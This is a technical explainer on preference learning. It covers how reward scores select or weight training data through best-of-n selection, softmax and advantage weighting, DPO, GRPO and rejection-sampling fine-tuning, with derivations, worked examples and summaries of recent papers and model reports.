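# Reward-weighted and best-of-n selection of training data in preference learning

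## Background: training on examples that a model has scored

Preference learning methods train a language model or a robot controller to produce outputs that people judge to be better. In one common form, developers generate several candidate outputs with the model, score them with a second model, and train the first model on the higher-scoring outputs. The literature calls the first model a policy because it determines what to do or write next in a given situation. The base policy is the version that generates the candidates, before any selection.

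Lambert's *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of a textbook on learning from human feedback, includes a worked example in which one prompt has four sampled responses, with scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. Developers could train the model on the 0.9 response alone, which is best-of-n selection with n equal to four. They could train it on all four and give higher-scoring responses more weight, usually in proportion to the exponential of the score (softmax weighting). Or they could pair the 0.9 response with the 0.3 response and train the model to favour the first. Each choice gives the model a different distribution of text to learn. All three rely on a proxy score, which estimates the true reward, the quality that developers actually want. The highest of several proxy scores tends to overestimate the true reward.

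### Reward models, critics and advantages

A reward model gives a whole response one score for quality. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the output layer with one that produces a single number, and then fit it to human comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from a public dataset. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma; another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that its information may be out of date. The dataset records that the user prefers the second answer, but it contains no score for either.

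To get numbers out of choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen response, $y_r$ for the rejected one and $r_\theta$ for the score. The model gives the probability of the observed choice as

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

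and the Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 differ by 0.6, which implies a 65% chance that a person picks the higher-scored response. The loss is 0.44 if they do. If they pick the other response, the loss is 1.04 and training moves the two scores closer together. Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* that developers typically go through the comparisons only once because reward models overfit easily.

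The loss depends only on the difference between scores. Adding a constant to every score for a given prompt changes no predicted choice, so comparisons can identify only relative rewards, as Liu and colleagues explain. Ranking four answers to the same prompt requires only these relative rewards, but applying a fixed cut-off across many prompts also assumes that a score of 0.7 means the same on each prompt, which the loss does not enforce.

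A critic estimates the total future reward of taking an action in a state. Developers need this estimate when a task has many steps but is scored only at the end, as when a robot laces a shoe. The same setup applies to text. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. A reward model scores a finished answer, whereas a critic predicts future reward from partway through, and the correct prediction depends on which policy will write the rest. The training data also differ, since a critic learns from recorded attempts and their outcomes and needs no comparisons.

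At the robotics company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, trained a network to predict, from the robot's current observation $o_t$, how much reward the rest of the attempt would bring. Strictly this is a value function $V$, since it scores situations and not actions. The action comes back in through the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the average one in the same situation:

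$$A(o_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N})\Big] - V(o_t).$$

The advantage is the reward collected over the next $N$ steps, plus the value of the place where the robot ends up, minus the value of the place where it started. For single responses to one prompt, it is simply the response's score minus the average score. The average of the four scores above is 0.575, so the best response has an advantage of 0.325 and the worst has an advantage of −0.275.

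### The losses that turn selected data into a policy

Once developers have chosen their responses, most of them use the ordinary supervised loss, the negative log-likelihood of each response under the policy $\pi_\theta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Minimising this loss makes every token of the response more probable. Roboticists call the same procedure behaviour cloning. The formula doesn't include the score, so unless developers add weights, a response that barely passed the filter counts as much as one that passed easily.

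KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. If a base policy gave four responses equal probability and training left only one of them, the divergence from the new policy to the old would be $\log 4$, or about 1.39 nats. Developers use the divergence as a penalty to keep a policy from drifting too far from its starting point. In supervised training on selected data, the average loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence from the distribution of the selected responses to the policy. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the policy therefore comes to imitate that distribution, including the effects of any mistakes in the scores used for selection.

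Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains on pairs. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a substitution. Suppose that the aim is the highest expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference. The best policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one response is subtracted from the other. The loss therefore needs no reward model, although a reward model has often picked the pairs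 beforehand.

### Where scores select the data

Developers can use scores to choose which responses a model learns to imitate. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, they choose prompts, sample several responses to each, score them, and run supervised training on the best. The same procedure can be used when a finished model answers users, but as Lambert stresses, this does not change the model. A scoring error then affects one answer at a time, whereas a scoring error during training affects the model's parameters.

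Developers can also use scores to decide which response in a pair is chosen and which is rejected. For the language model Index, developers sampled responses to writing prompts, scored them with their own reward model and paired them for DPO (*Index SLM Technical Report*, 2026). Developers can build pairs without scores too. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model, they deliberately built pairs with a wide gap in quality. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of these pairs matched a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, on the assumption that the larger model writes better. Another 125,000 relied on a GPT model's judgments of the responses.

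In robotics, a critic's scores can determine which actions a robot learns to copy. ByteDance's *GR-RL* (2025) used human demonstrations full of fumbles and hesitations to teach a two-armed robot to thread a shoelace. The team trained a critic on successful and failed attempts, creating extra failures by cutting demonstrations off where the operator had to retry. They then dropped every step after which the critic's estimate fell by more than a set threshold. Imitating the filtered demonstrations instead of the full set raised the success rate from 45.7% to 61.6%. The critic here scored human actions. If it had to score actions proposed by the policy, some might be unlike anything in its training data.

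Amin and colleagues decided against filtering because it discards or nearly discards much of the data. They kept every action and gave the robot's policy an extra input that marks whether the critic's estimate of the action's advantage was high.

### How policy-gradient training differs

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning uses the scores of bad samples as well as good ones. GRPO, one version of it, samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and divides by the standard deviation. The four scores above become 1.36, −1.15, −0.73 and 0.52. The update raises the probability of responses with positive numbers and lowers that of responses with negative ones. Supervised training on the winner lowers the probability of the other responses only because probabilities must sum to one, so how badly they scored has no effect. DPO falls between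 the two because it lowers the probability of the rejected response relative to the chosen one.

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which ignores failed samples, on counting puzzles, using a 4-billion-parameter model and a program that checks each answer exactly. When both methods had the same prompts and the same 19,200 samples, GRPO scored 8.4 points higher on an easy set of prompts and 9.2 points higher on a mixed set. On prompts that the base model sometimes solves, GRPO reached 77.8% accuracy and rejection-sampling fine-tuning reached 66.9%, about the same as the base model (67.3%). Poor settings are unlikely to explain the gap, since only rejection-sampling fine-tuning had its settings tuned, over 27 runs.

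Failed samples cannot explain the whole gap either. GRPO also draws fresh samples from the improving policy at every step. When Chaudhry refreshed the supervised method's data over three rounds, that method recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The experiment covers one artificial task and one small model. The checker made no mistakes about the answers, so the experiment also does not show how the two methods compare when the scores are wrong.

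### Why developers use selection, and two recent pipelines

Even if policy gradients can do better, selection has advantages that are mostly practical. PPO, the policy-gradient algorithm of the early chat models, requires repeated sampling from a changing policy and a value function trained alongside it. Liu and colleagues count these requirements among its main drawbacks. Selection needs one round of sampling, one round of scoring and the supervised training code that every developer already has. It works offline, so people can inspect the data, mix them with other data or use them to train a different model. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), a mathematical account of language models, also credits selection with avoiding the instability of online reinforcement learning. For some robot policies, there is also a technical reason to use selection.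 Policy gradients need a formula for the probability of an action, and these policies generate actions by flow matching, which gives no convenient one.

Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field, with no standard implementation and no agreed explanation of why it works so well. Two model reports from 2026 describe it in unusual detail.

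*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the Meta model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each prompt taken from user traffic, the team picked the most suitable of several candidate models, sampled multiple responses from it, scored them with a reward model and kept the top one if it cleared a fixed threshold. They combined the selected responses with other data for supervised training of a 70-billion-parameter model. They then ran a small round of DPO to make urgent fixes to safety and style, followed by online reinforcement learning. The team rebuilt the selected dataset for every generation so that it stayed close to what the current model would write. They also compared the length, emoji and stock phrases of accepted and rejected responses to check whether the reward model was favouring surface features.

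In week-long tests on users, seven of the eight models released after launch raised engagement over the previous version. The largest gains were 8.8% on a measure of how many people engaged and 19.4% on a measure of how much they engaged. Those gains came from the whole cycle, including reinforcement learning, so they do not show how much selection contributed. The true reward in this pipeline is also engagement rather than answer quality.

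Tencent selected training data between two stages of reinforcement learning when it built *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model that interprets images and plans actions for robots. The team first trained a policy by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, then used it to generate four chains of reasoning for each question in a large pool. The team kept a chain if its final answer passed the check and a language model rated the reasoning as coherent and grounded in the image, and favoured questions on which the remaining chains agreed. The team then trained a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on the resulting million or so examples, because the reinforcement-learned policy had become too narrow to build on, and ran the second stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had used a similar method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), where rejection sampling from a reinforcement-learning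 checkpoint supplied about 600,000 of the roughly 800,000 supervised examples.

These two pipelines select answers produced through reinforcement learning and use them for another round of supervised training. The selection relies largely on answers that developers can check. Meta's team had no such way to check whether a conversation was good, so it depended far more on the reward model being right.

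## Weighting examples by the exponential of their reward

The threshold that Meta's team applied gives each response either full weight or none. Softmax weighting instead gives each response a weight proportional to the exponential of its reward. This exponential form follows from maximizing expected reward minus a KL penalty, the same objective from which DPO is derived.

### Deriving the weight

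Write $\pi_0$ for the base policy and $\beta$ for the temperature. For each prompt, the aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

To prove the solution given for DPO, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big],$$

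where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Statisticians call $\pi^*$ an exponentially tilted version of $\pi_0$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta \log Z(x)$. When this replaces $r$ in the objective, the $\pi_0$ terms cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy.

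Developers cannot sample from $\pi^*$ directly, but they do have samples from $\pi_0$. Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, get from there to a training loss in two steps. They first swap the arguments of the divergence and minimise $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \| \pi_\theta)$ in place of $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi^*)$. The original direction is an average over the changing policy and so needs new samples after every update, whereas the swapped one is an average over $\pi^*$, which stays fixed. They then rewrite the average over $\pi^*$ as a weighted average over $\pi_0$:

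$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\, \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

This is the ordinary supervised loss with a weight on each response. With $K$ samples for a prompt, the average of their exponentiated scores serves as an estimate of $Z(x)$, and the weights become the softmax weights multiplied by $K$. (Soft best-of-n uses the same softmax weights to pick one response at random.)

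If the model can represent $\pi^*$ exactly, reversing the direction of the divergence does not change the optimum, since both directions are zero there. Mu and colleagues also prove that the two directions nearly agree for any policy close to $\pi^*$. Further away, they can favour different policies. The reinforcement learning direction mostly penalises probability placed on bad responses, while weighted fine-tuning mostly penalises low probability on responses that $\pi^*$ makes likely.

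Mu and colleagues applied the loss to reasoning problems in which a model may try again after a fixed message that its answer was wrong. An attempt got a higher reward if it succeeded in fewer turns and a lower one if the model repeated itself. They trained only on the last turn of each attempt, because the earlier turns of a successful attempt are wrong answers and weighting the whole attempt would have reinforced those too. Training only on the last turn departs from the exact derivation, but the trained models matched or beat models trained by multi-turn reinforcement learning. A program checked the answers, so the result is little evidence of how well the weighting works with a reward model that makes mistakes.

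### A worked example

Suppose that the base policy is equally likely to give four responses, with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the response scoring 0 | 0.032 | 0.002 |
| Weight of the response scoring 1 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| Weight of the response scoring 2 | 0.237 | 0.117 |
| Weight of the response scoring 3 | 0.644 | 0.865 |
| Expected score | 2.49 | 2.84 |
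| KL divergence from the base policy, in nats | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Effective sample size | 2.1 | 1.3 |

At temperature 1, the objective is the expected score minus the divergence from the base policy. The tilted distribution achieves 2.05. Always giving the top response would raise the expected score to 3, but the divergence would be 1.39 nats, for a total of 1.61. Leaving the base policy unchanged would give 1.5.

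For weights that sum to one, the effective sample size is $1/\sum_i w_i^2$. It is roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would give an equally noisy average. It equals 4 for four equal weights and 1 when one sample has all the weight. At temperature 0.5, a developer who generates and scores four responses effectively trains on little more than one.

Temperature has the same units as the score, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving the temperature. The four responses in the introduction scored 0.9, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. At temperature 1 their weights are 0.34, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.28, and the effective sample size is 3.8. A temperature that puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring response with one reward model can therefore give responses nearly equal weights with another.

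### When a baseline cancels and when it matters

Subtracting the same number $b(x)$ from every score for a prompt does not change $\pi^*$, because it multiplies every $e^{r/\beta}$ and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, $e^{-b(x)/\beta}$. Scores of 100, 101, 102 and 103 therefore give the same weights as in the table. This suits reward models, whose scores are fixed only up to such a constant.

The cancellation depends on dividing by $Z(x)$ separately for each prompt. Robot data rarely allow that, because a robot seldom visits exactly the same state twice, so there is no group of actions to normalise over. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* that advantage-weighted regression treats $Z$ as 1 and uses the exponentiated advantage without normalising it.

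The baseline determines how much each prompt or state counts. Suppose that, at temperature 1, every response to one prompt scores 10 and every response to another scores 0. Neither prompt gives any reason to prefer one response to another, but without a baseline the first gets about 22,000 times as much weight as the second. Subtracting each prompt's average score gives every response a weight of 1. A model that could fit every prompt separately would reach the same solution with or without the baseline, but real models share parameters across prompts, and the heavily weighted prompts dominate the gradient.

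Subtracting a baseline only partly equalizes the weight of different prompts, because prompts with widely spread scores still count for more. After subtracting the mean, the four responses in the worked example have an average weight of 1.7 at temperature 1 and 5.8 at temperature 0.5, compared with 1 for a prompt whose responses all tie. The extra weight can be useful, because prompts with widely spread scores carry more information about which response is better. But if a reward model gives more extreme scores on one topic, it will also pull training towards that topic.

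In *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation*, Padarha (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter teacher model write eight responses to each question, which a program scored for correctness, length and format. Padarha standardised the scores within each question and converted them into softmax weights that sum to one. The teacher serves as the base policy, so the student learns a tilted version of the teacher's distribution. A 1.5-billion-parameter student trained this way solved 91.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, compared with 72.9% for the same model trained only on the teacher's best responses. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the weighted student scored lower, at 23.6% compared with 30.1%. Padarha's loss also penalised wrong answers, so neither difference measures the effect of the weights alone.

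### From reward-weighted to advantage-weighted regression

Peters and Schaal introduced reward-weighted regression in their 2007 work on robot control. Each round samples actions from the current policy, weights each action by the exponential of the total reward that followed it, and fits a new policy by maximizing the weighted log-likelihood of those actions. Standard versions then discard the data and sample again.

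Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, made two main changes. They asked for the largest expected improvement over the policy that had collected the data, subject to a limit on the KL divergence from it. This puts the advantage in the exponent in place of the raw reward:

$$w(s,a) = \exp\left(\frac{R(s,a) - V(s)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $R$ is the total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V$ is a learned value function. They also kept data from earlier policies in a buffer and trained on the mixture, which uses each sample many times. In their experiments on simulated robots and animated characters, the baseline proved crucial. They replaced the adaptive temperature of earlier methods with a fixed constant and found that it worked well.

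Both methods measure distance from the latest data-collecting policy, which changes from round to round. If the rewards stay fixed, each fit is exact and each round samples only from the newest policy, then after $k$ rounds the policy is proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{kr/\beta}$. Ten rounds at temperature 5 therefore produce the same policy as one round at 0.5, and further rounds concentrate it further on high-reward outputs. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues applied advantage-weighted regression to language models online and attribute the instability they saw to this changing reference policy.

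He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, added a fixed anchor. Their objective contains two KL penalties, one of strength $\alpha$ towards a frozen reference policy and one of strength $\beta$ towards the current policy $\pi_t$. The weight becomes a product:

$$w(x,y) = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}} \exp\left(\frac{A(x,y)}{\alpha+\beta}\right).$$

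The first factor shrinks the weight of any response that the current policy makes much more likely than the reference did. With exact fits and fixed rewards, repeated rounds now converge to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\alpha}$ divided by its normaliser, instead of sharpening indefinitely. The current-policy penalty affects only how fast the policy reaches this limit. He and colleagues also dropped the learned value function and used the mean score of several sampled responses as the baseline, which is easy with language models because they can answer the same prompt repeatedly. In practice they also standardised the advantages across each batch, so the limit describes their method only approximately.

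He and colleagues compared this training method with repeated fine-tuning on best-of-n samples, using a language model's scores as rewards and GPT-4-Turbo as the final judge. On helpfulness, the weighted model beat the reference responses 92.7% of the time, compared with 88.3% for the best-of-n model. On summarisation, both models won about 98% of the time, but the best-of-n model's summaries averaged 409 characters and the weighted model's averaged 250. The comparison uses each method's best checkpoint, and the methods differ in several ways at once, since the weighted method has both softer selection and an explicit anchor.

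### Clipping weights and moving them into the sampler

Exponential weights can become very large. An advantage of 3 at temperature 0.5 gives a weight of about 403, and one such sample can dominate a batch. Peng et al. therefore capped each weight at a fixed maximum. He et al. capped the product of their two factors, so that the cap does not further reduce the weight of a response whose high advantage is already offset by a small first factor.

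Capping the weights changes what the model learns. In the worked example at temperature 0.5, subtracting the mean reward gives weights of 0.05, 0.37, 2.7 and 20. A cap of 5 cuts the top response's share of the total weight from 86% to 61% and raises the second response's share from 12% to 33%. The effective sample size rises from 1.3 to 2.0, close to its value at temperature 1. Unlike a higher temperature, the cap preserves the ratios among the lower three weights and erases any differences among weights above 5.

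Larchenko (2026), in *Learning to Fold*, clipped the advantage itself to between −2 and 2 before taking the exponential. The weights therefore run from 0.14 to 7.4, so no video frame can count more than about 55 times as much as another. Larchenko's system came first of 62 teams in simulation and second in the real-world final of the LeHome Challenge, a contest in which two robot arms fold clothes.

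Larchenko also left the loss unweighted and applied the weights when choosing training data:

$$P(\text{load frame } i) \propto e^{\text{clip}(A_i,\, -2,\, 2)}.$$

Sampling examples in proportion to their weights gives the same gradient on average as weighting the loss, but it saves computation. With a weighted loss, the computer still has to load a bad frame, decode its images and run them through the network before multiplying the result by a small number. A weighted sampler almost never loads that frame. It loads good frames more often, but the repeats add no new information. If one response holds 86% of the weight, it will make up about 86% of the samples used in training.

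The sampler can bias the other predictions of a network that does several jobs. Larchenko's policy also predicted the chance of success and the type of garment, and training those predictions on a stream enriched with good frames would make the network overestimate its chance of success. Larchenko corrected for this by weighting the prediction losses by the inverse of each frame's sampling probability. The winning system achieved 79.6% success in simulation, but it also gave the policy the advantage as an input, as Amin and colleagues did. In some settings it also chose among several candidate actions at run time. Larchenko ran few controlled comparisons, so the contribution of the weighted sampler is unknown.

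### Filtering as a special case

With rewards of 0 and 1, softmax weighting gives a success $e^{1/\beta}$ times the weight of a failure, where $\beta$ is the temperature. This factor is 2.7 at temperature 1 and 148 at temperature 0.2. As the temperature approaches zero, the relative weight of failures also approaches zero, and the method becomes equivalent to filtering out failures. Using the 0/1 reward itself as the weight gives the same result.

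Filtering is closely related to REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, which multiplies the gradient of each sample's log-probability by its reward, so a failure with reward 0 contributes nothing. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that when the samples come from the current policy, the REINFORCE gradient equals the supervised gradient on the successes, multiplied by the share of samples that succeeded. This holds only for the first update, because the policy then changes and the stored samples no longer come from it.

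Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe what happens after the first update. Let $R$ be 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The expected reward of the new policy, written as an average over the base policy's samples, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\, R\right],$$

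provided that the base policy can produce everything that the new one does. Any positive number $u$ satisfies $u \geq 1 + \log u$. Applying this to the ratio of probabilities gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[R] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[R \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

The first term on the right is proportional to the log-likelihood of the successful samples. Supervised training on filtered data therefore maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective.

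The inequality is exact only when $u = 1$, where the new policy equals the old one. Suppose the base policy succeeds 10% of the time on a prompt with one right answer, and let $p$ be the new policy's success rate. The bound is then $0.1\,(1 + \log(p/0.1))$. It equals the true success rate at $p = 0.1$, but is only 0.26 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.33 at $p = 1$. Its slope also falls as $p$ rises, so at $p = 0.5$ a small further gain in success raises the bound by only a fifth as much as it raises the true success rate.

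The policy that maximizes a loose bound may not maximize the true objective. Qin and Springenberg give an example with two levers, where the left succeeds half the time and the right always succeeds. If the base policy pulls each equally often, a third of the successful pulls are of the left lever. A model trained on those successes pulls left a third of the time and succeeds 83% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the true objective would teach the model to always pull right.

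Their remedy is to weight each successful sample by $q/\pi_0$, where $q$ is a slightly older copy of the policy in training, so that samples the improving policy now favours count for more. The bound tightens as $q$ approaches the current policy, but the ratios become more uneven and the gradient noisier, so they clip the ratios.

Tightening the bound can make the trained model worse. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) studied dynamic fine-tuning, a related method that weights each example by the model's current probability of producing it. They proved that its bound is tighter than that of plain supervised training whenever those probabilities differ. But the model then concentrates on examples that already have high probability, which raises their weights further and reduces the effective sample size. To stop this, they added a KL penalty towards the original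 model. With 10,000 medical questions as training data, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 31.4% before training, 33.4% after plain supervised training, 29.2% after dynamic fine-tuning and 42.0% with the penalty. On maths, dynamic fine-tuning did nearly as well without the penalty (27.8%) as with it (28.8%). The training data were existing worked answers rather than the model's own samples, but the feedback loop does not depend on who wrote them.

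### What positive weights leave out

Weighting only redistributes probability over responses that the base policy can already produce. If $\pi_0$ gives a response zero probability, so does $\pi^*$ at any temperature. Finite sampling is more restrictive, because a response with a 1% chance of appearing in one sample has only about a 4% chance of appearing among four, and no weighting scheme can upweight a response that was never sampled. The trained network may carry a behaviour over from one prompt to another, but only if that behaviour appears somewhere in the data.

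Exponential weights are also always positive, so the model is trained to imitate even the worst response. In the worked example at temperature 1, the response that scored 0 still receives 3% of the weight. When all four responses are bad, normalising within the prompt still divides the full weight among them. Padarha avoided this by keeping a question only if the teacher had answered it correctly at least once.

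Leaving out negative examples stabilises training. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that without them the objective has an upper limit, but it also encourages the policy to stay near the data, which restricts how far the policy can improve before developers must sample again. For robots, Larchenko thinks the stability is worth the restricted improvement. Workable movements are a tiny fraction of all possible movements, so pushing a policy away from a bad one mostly pushes it towards others that do not work. Larchenko calls this preference a subjective bet, and accepts that reweighting explores very little.

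Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, take the opposite side for language models and give failed samples negative weights. Doing this naively breaks training. With a reward $r < 0$, the loss $-r \log \pi_\theta$ falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, and its slope with respect to that probability, $-r/\pi_\theta$, grows without limit. The optimiser can keep lowering the loss by making an already unlikely response still less likely. RIFT keeps the logarithm for successes and replaces it with the probability itself for failures:

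$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RIFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{successes}}\big[r \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{failures}}\big[r\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The second term is bounded because a probability lies between 0 and 1. For long text, this penalty needs to act on the probabilities of single tokens or on their average. A 300-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.9 has a total probability of about $2 \times 10^{-14}$, so a penalty on that total would have almost no effect.

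The RIFT team drew eight answers to each of several thousand maths problems and gave correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones −0.2. They compared RIFT with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trained on the correct answers alone. The largest gain came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 3,000 problems, which averaged 37.0% over seven benchmarks with RIFT and 25.6% with rejection sampling. In five other combinations of model and dataset, the gain was about 2 to 4 points. Some of the difference may come from the training setup, because the team used a learning rate five times higher for rejection sampling, and different software. All the rewards came from checking final answers. If a reward model were used instead and wrongly marked a good response as a failure, RIFT would push the policy away from that response, whereas softmax weighting would only give it less weight.

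## Training on the best of n samples

Best-of-n selection keeps only the highest-scoring of n sampled responses, whereas softmax weighting gives every response some weight. Supervised training on the selected responses is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Much of the mathematics below comes from work on using best-of-n to choose which response to show a user. It also applies to training data because the selected responses have the same distribution in both uses.

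### The algorithm and its selection rule

Developers sample n responses to each prompt from a model, score them, and then train the same model on the best responses with supervised learning. Lambert notes that reusing every prompt from the earlier supervised stage is simplest but can cause some overfitting.

*RAFT* (2023) presents an early version of this method for language and image models. It stresses that generation and training are separate steps, so the method needs less GPU memory than PPO.

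In the selection step, developers can keep the best response to each prompt, or pool the responses to all prompts and keep those with the highest scores. Lambert compares the two rules on five prompts with four responses each.

| Prompt | Scores | Best per prompt | Top five overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
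| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

Pooling drops prompt 5 and takes two responses from prompt 3. This is sensible if a score of 0.6 means that even the best answer to prompt 5 is poor. But comparisons determine a reward model's scores only up to a constant for each prompt, so prompt 5 may just have a lower constant. Pooling also favours any prompt whose responses all score high, even if those responses are equally good.

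Keeping every response that passes a check has a similar effect. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) samples eight attempts from a small language model at each search question, maths problem or chess puzzle, and trains the model on every attempt that a program accepts. The training data therefore includes eight examples from a problem that the model always solves, but at most one from a problem that it rarely solves.

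Other teams select the best sample for each prompt but also require it to meet a minimum standard, as Meta did for its AI characters. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) does this for a model that predicts which item a user will choose next. A teacher model writes several chains of reasoning for each user. A frozen scoring model then measures how much each chain raises the probability of the item the user actually chose, compared with predicting from the user's history alone. The method selects the chain that raises this probability most and rejects any chain that does not raise it.

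As an easy control for any of these rules, Lambert suggests training a second model on the same number of randomly chosen responses. If the model trained on high-scoring responses does no better, the scores provide no useful signal for those prompts.

### The distribution of the winners

Suppose that no two responses have the same score and that the base policy practically never produces the same response twice. Let $u(y)$ be the probability that a new response from the base policy scores lower than $y$. This is the score quantile of $y$, which is 0.5 for a median response and close to 1 for the best. If $y$ is drawn from the base policy, $u(y)$ is uniform between 0 and 1.

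The winner's quantile is below $u$ only if all $n$ quantiles are, which has probability $u^n$. The density is the derivative, $n u^{n-1}$, so the winners follow

$$\pi_n(y \mid x) = n\, u(y)^{n-1}\, \pi_0(y \mid x).$$

With n equal to 4, selection makes the very best responses four times as likely, a median response half as likely and a response at the lower quartile a sixteenth as likely. Selection can make a response at most n times as likely as before. The formula uses only the responses' ranks, not their scores.

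The KL divergence from the base policy is the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ over the winners. The average of $\log u$ over the winners is $-1/n$, which gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_0) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The win rate is the probability that the best of $n$ responses outscores one fresh response from the base policy. If we draw $n+1$ responses and set one aside as the opponent, each is equally likely to score highest. The opponent therefore wins with probability $1/(n+1)$, and the win rate is $n/(n+1)$.

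| n | KL divergence, in nats | Win rate against the base policy | Share of winners from the base policy's top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 34% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 81% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 99.9% |

Going from 16 samples to 64 raises the win rate by about four points, but it quadruples the sampling compute and adds 1.34 nats of divergence.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the divergence formula is only an upper bound when the base policy can produce the same response more than once, though many papers have treated it as exact. The exact probability that best-of-n selects $y$ is $F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$, where $F(y)$ is the probability that a base response scores no higher than $y$ and $F^-(y)$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower.

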